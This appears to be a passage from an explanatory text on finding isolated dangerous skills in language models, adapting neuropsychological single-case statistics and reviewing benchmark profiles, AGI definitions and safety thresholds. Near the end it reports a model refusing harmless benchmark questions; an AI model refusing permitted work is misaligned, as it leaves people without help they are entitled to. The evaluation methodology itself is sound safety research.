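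These judgements apply to one system working alone, and people rarely use AI that way. A scientist who runs a design tool supplies the abilities the tool lacks. A general model might supply some of them too, by operating the tool and reading documents that its developer had kept out of its training data. A tool that cannot plan and a general model that cannot design could therefore each look harmless when tested separately, yet be able to do both when used together.

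## Tests that look for uneven profiles

Clinical neuropsychologists usually look beyond a patient's total score. They test many abilities, compare each result with those of similar healthy people, and then compare the patient's results with one another. An evaluator can use much the same method to look for an isolated skill in a language model.

### Reading a profile

*Genetic contributions to visuospatial cognition in Williams syndrome* describes two patients who each lack some of the genes missing in Williams syndrome, a condition that usually impairs spatial ability. On scales where 100 is average, the patient HR scored 80 for verbal ability, 73 for spatial ability and 98 for non-verbal reasoning. The mean of these scores is about 84, but her reasoning was close to average and her spatial score was in the lowest 4% of the population. The other patient, JB, scored 59 for verbal ability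 and 47 for spatial ability, and did badly on every measure. A total score would describe JB's abilities fairly well but would hide the gap between HR's reasoning and her spatial ability.

A profile also depends on the comparison group. Ferreira-Correia, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations*, studied South Africans with a very rare inherited disease that resembles Huntington's. They compared each patient with about 20 healthy people of similar age, education and language background, because poor schooling can lower test scores just as illness can. The matched group stands in for the patient before the disease. An evaluator of a language model may not need a stand-in, because the developer often still has an earlier version of the same model.

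The disease slows people's movements, so a poor result on a timed test may be weak evidence about their thinking. Where test scores correlated with speed, Ferreira-Correia and colleagues also checked whether the deficit remained after adjusting for speed.

Profiles with many scores produce false alarms. The researchers analysed 33 scores per patient and counted a score as a deficit if fewer than 5% of healthy people would score that low. If the 33 scores were independent, a healthy person would have an 82% chance of at least one "deficit" (1 − 0.95³³). Mental test scores correlate, so the real chance is lower, but a single low score in a long profile is weak evidence of a deficit until a second test confirms it.

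### One model against a small control group

Suppose that 20 models with about the same overall score as a new model average 50 on a cyber test, with a standard deviation of 10. The new model scores 75. That is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but both the mean and the standard deviation are only estimates from 20 models. In 1998 John Crawford and David Howell popularised a test for this situation in neuropsychology, which Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, set out as follows:

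t = (score − control mean) ÷ (*s* × √((*n* + 1) ÷ *n*))

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the controls' scores and *n* is the number of controls. The square root term accounts for two sources of uncertainty. A single model's score varies around the true mean with a variance of *s*², and the estimated mean has an error variance of *s*² ÷ *n*. These add up to *s*² × (*n* + 1) ÷ *n*.

1. The new model is 75 − 50 = 25 points above the control mean.
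2. The square root of 21 ÷ 20 is about 1.025, so the denominator is 10.25.
3. Dividing 25 by 10.25 gives t = 2.44.
4. With *n* − 1 = 19 degrees of freedom, the chance of a value at least this high is about 0.012.

This probability is one-tailed. It counts only unusually high scores, whereas neuropsychologists looking for deficits count only low ones. Rittmo and McIntosh show that it also estimates the share of comparable models that would score 75 or more, here about 1.2%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from under 0.1% to about 6%. Treating the 20 models as the whole population would have given 0.6%, making the new model look twice as rare. With only five controls and the same mean and standard deviation, the probability would be about 4.2%.

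The test assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Scores for a dangerous skill may not, since most models might score near zero while a few do well. In *Testing for a deficit in single-case studies* (2006), Crawford and others simulated control scores that were lopsided, with unusually many extreme values. With small control groups, the false alarm rate rose from the intended 5% to as much as 10%.

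The rarity of a score also doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. If all 20 controls had scored about 75 on exploit writing, a new model with the same score would look normal but be just as dangerous.

### Comparing two scores from the same model

Crawford and the statistician Paul Garthwaite extended the method to the difference between two tests. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the new model's distance above the control mean on each test, *s*₁ and *s*₂ the two standard deviations, and *r* the correlation between the tests among the controls. If both tests use the same scale, then:

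t = (*d*₁ − *d*₂) ÷ √((*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r s*₁*s*₂) × (*n* + 1) ÷ *n*)

Suppose the new model scores 55 on a mathematics test where the 20 controls again have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The model is 25 points above the control mean on the cyber test and 5 points above in mathematics, a difference of 20. If the tests correlate at 0.7, the denominator is √(60 × 1.05) = 7.9 and t is 2.52. A difference this large in either direction has a probability of about 0.02.

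If the tests were uncorrelated, the denominator would be 14.5 and t only 1.38, which is unremarkable. A strong correlation between tests therefore makes a lopsided model easier to recognise. The general factor also makes a departure from the usual pattern more informative, though people sometimes cite it as a reason not to bother with separate scores.

When two tests use different scales, the evaluator has to convert both scores to standard deviations, which adds uncertainty because the standard deviations are estimates too. Crawford and Garthwaite's revised test accounts for this uncertainty, and its false alarm rate stays close to 5% even with five controls. But according to Rittmo and McIntosh, the rate starts to climb once both scores are more than two standard deviations from the mean in the same direction, and at eight it is nearly 35%. A new frontier model would have scores this extreme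 if it were compared with much older models, so the controls need to have similar overall scores. Crawford and Garthwaite's later Bayesian methods can also adjust for other variables, which for language models might include size or release date.

Ferreira-Correia and colleagues use a strict definition of a "classical" dissociation, which requires a normal score on one test, a deficit on another, and an unusually large difference between them. The last condition excludes patients who score just above the cut-off on one test and just below it on the other. For a dangerous skill, the equivalent would be an ordinary mathematics score, an exceptionally high cyber score, and a gap between them that few controls would show.

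### Related models are not independent controls

Both tests treat 20 controls as 20 independent observations. If all 20 were slightly altered copies of one model, their scores would hardly differ, so the standard deviation would be tiny and almost any other model would look extremely unusual.

In a less extreme case, the 20 controls come from only six independent families, and the evaluator keeps one model from each. If the mean and standard deviation stay the same, t falls from 2.44 to 2.31, the degrees of freedom fall from 19 to 5, and the one-tailed probability rises from 0.012 to 0.034. The new model still looks unusual, but the evidence for a separate cyber skill is much weaker.

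Choosing models from different companies only partly solves the problem. *CogGym* (2026), a benchmark built from published psychology experiments, compared how closely models' answers match people's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments. Some of this overlap occurs because certain experiments are harder, which doesn't harm the comparison. Similar training data is more of a concern, because it can make the controls vary less than independent models would.

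### Three neuropsychological tests adapted for models

Besides its factor analysis of 156 models, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* introduced NeuroCognition, a battery made from three tests that psychologists use with people. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out which pattern is missing from a three-by-three grid. In the Spatial Working Memory test, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to reopen any known to be empty. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning, the kind of task that K.M. found so hard.

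The researchers gave ten models text and image versions of each test. The models could see all their earlier moves, so the box test measured how well they used information rather than whether they remembered it.

The models did better with text than with images on all three tests. In one condition of the box test, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the picture, although the description contained no new information. Several models scored close to zero on the harder image version.

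The human results suggest that the image versions aren't simply harder. Eleven volunteers did about equally well with text and images on the box test. On Raven's matrices, people averaged 81% with images, while nine volunteers got about 44% right with text. That comparison is rough, because the image figure comes from an earlier study with different people and puzzles. Still, the best models matched or beat the volunteers on text and many fell behind on images, a reversal that a single scale of ability cannot explain.

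People and models also struggled with different parts of the box test. The volunteers improved when they could see their earlier moves, so remembering was the hard part for them. Many models chose badly even with a full record of their moves. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro struggled with the same versions of the tests as people did. For the other eight models, agreement with people on which versions were hard was close to zero or negative.

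The total score on NeuroCognition nevertheless correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, so that average accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in the total. The individual tests seem to provide more independent information. Scores on the image version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the same average, though with at most ten models the true correlation could easily be 0.5.

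### A definition of AGI by ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a broader profile. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The profile covers ten abilities, drawn from a theory that grew out of Cattell's and Carroll's work on human intelligence. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to a total of 100.

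| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled in two years, but three of the ten abilities did not improve. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a profile rather like H.M.'s.

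Critics object to adding up the ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage would still earn 9 points from those two abilities, and doubts that anyone would call it generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) likewise objects that a plain average can hide a complete lack of ability in one area behind great strength in another.

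One possible remedy for hidden weaknesses is a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the overall score zero. But it obscures an isolated strength even more than a plain average does. If a system scores 20% on nine abilities and 100% on the tenth, its plain average is 28% and its geometric mean is 23.5%. A measure of how close a system is to AGI should perhaps penalise gaps, but someone looking for a dangerous skill needs the ten separate scores, especially the highest.

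### Consistency on easy questions

Unevenness can also show up when a model answers the same question more than once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers asked each model every question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all 16 times correctly if asked each variant in a group four times.

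The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure, which requires all 16 answers to a question to be correct. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on the stricter measure, at 92.4%, and got 97.8% on a single try. If its errors had been spread randomly across the questions, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because it failed the same few questions nearly every time and answered the rest correctly almost every time. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got right.

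The stricter score does not show that people are more reliable than models. On the questions for which Kelly and colleagues collected human answers, people were right 91% of the time, less often than the best models. Each person answered a question only once, so nobody knows how people would do on the stricter measure. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so models probably fail everyday questions less often.

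People and models again had difficulty with different tasks. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had trouble counting objects and reading text in images. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. Visual errors accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, so the weakness with images that NeuroCognition found in 2025 models was still present in late 2026. Different models also tended to fail the same question within a group. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they rarely failed the other three.

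The shape of a profile can depend on how long the model has to think. When Gemini 4 Carbon had little time, it met the strict standard on 55% of the groups involving mathematics or exact rules and 67% of the visual ones. With more time, it met the standard on 97.5% and 70%. The difference in thinking time made the same model look better at vision in one test and better at mathematics in the other, which is a resource artefact.

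For a dangerous skill, an average success rate can understate the risk. Suppose a model's exploits work 10% of the time. The model would score low on a single attempt and even lower on a measure of consistency, but 30 independent attempts would have a 96% chance of producing at least one working exploit, which is all an attacker who can check the results needs. An evaluator should therefore also report how often a model succeeds at least once in many attempts.

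### What safety rules measure

Developers and governments also have to decide when a model needs closer testing or stronger safeguards. Some of their rules are based on particular abilities, and others on a general quantity such as the amount of computing used in training.

Company safety frameworks mostly set thresholds by domain. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model reached the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat, even if its scores in other domains were ordinary.

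Unlike Crawford and Howell's test, such a threshold is absolute, so it applies even when every leading model has the same dangerous skill. Measuring whether a model has reached it is difficult. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks and still gave an uncertain result. Most developers rely on faster tests as proxies for the real harm.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a general trigger, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A common estimate of the operations used in training is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Training a model with 7 billion weights on 500 billion tokens would take about 2 × 10²² operations, roughly a five-hundredth of the threshold.

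A developer can calculate the computing power needed for training before it begins, and a model cannot lower that figure by refusing to answer. But computing power does not measure what a model learned, so a compute threshold would treat O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models alike.

Under the Act, the European Commission can also designate a smaller model on grounds other than compute, and developers of designated models must test them for specific risks. The general trigger is therefore a first filter, followed by domain tests. This is reasonable for dangers that require many abilities at once, but less reliable for a small specialised model, which may never reach the domain tests unless somebody already suspects a risk.

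Anthropic uses a general index to track whether AI progress is speeding up. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists a score of 159.2 for Claude Mythos Preview on an "Anthropic ECI".

An index suits this purpose because AI research draws on many abilities, but it is much less suited to finding one unusual skill. Epoch AI estimated GPT-5.5 Pro's score on the public index at 161.7, with a plausible range of 159.0 to 164.9. In the earlier example with 40 benchmarks, an outstanding ability to write exploits added less than one point, which would be too small to distinguish from error in the estimate.

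### Misleading low scores and untested abilities

A high score on a well-controlled test is good evidence of an ability, but a low score may only mean that the test was poor. On the text version of Raven's matrices, Claude Sonnet 4 got 56% right when choosing from eight options and 38.5% when writing its own answers. GPT-5's score rose from 54% to 60.5% with the same change in format. An evaluator who used only one format would have concluded either that the models were about equal (multiple choice) or that GPT-5 was far ahead (written answers).

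Some failures have little to do with the ability being tested. On the box test, weaker models often named a box that did not exist, which suggests they had misread the picture. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the attempts in *Humanity's First Exam*, although the questions were harmless. Counting those refusals as correct would have raised its strict score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Refusals could distort a test of exploit writing far more, because developers train models to refuse requests for exploits.

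An evaluator can change the answer format, as Warrington and Shallice did when they let K.F. point to digits instead of saying them. The evaluator can also allow more thinking time, provide better tools, or test a version of the model that does not refuse. If the score stays low under all these conditions, it becomes more likely that the model lacks the ability, though someone may still find a method that raises the score.

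Untested abilities are harder to deal with. Neither NeuroCognition nor *Humanity's First Exam* tests exploit writing or knowledge of weapons, and *A Definition of AGI* deliberately leaves out specialised know-how. A model could have a complete profile on all three and still have a dangerous skill that none of them tests.

Evaluators can at least search more widely. Kelly and colleagues began by collecting model failures that people had shared on social media, which revealed kinds of error they might not have thought of themselves. Users could report surprising strengths too, although someone who discovers a dangerous one may prefer to keep it secret. *CogGym* recommends following up the experiments on which two models disagree most, because these reveal the most about how the models differ. An evaluator looking for dangerous skills could start with the tasks that one model completes and its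 closest peers do not.
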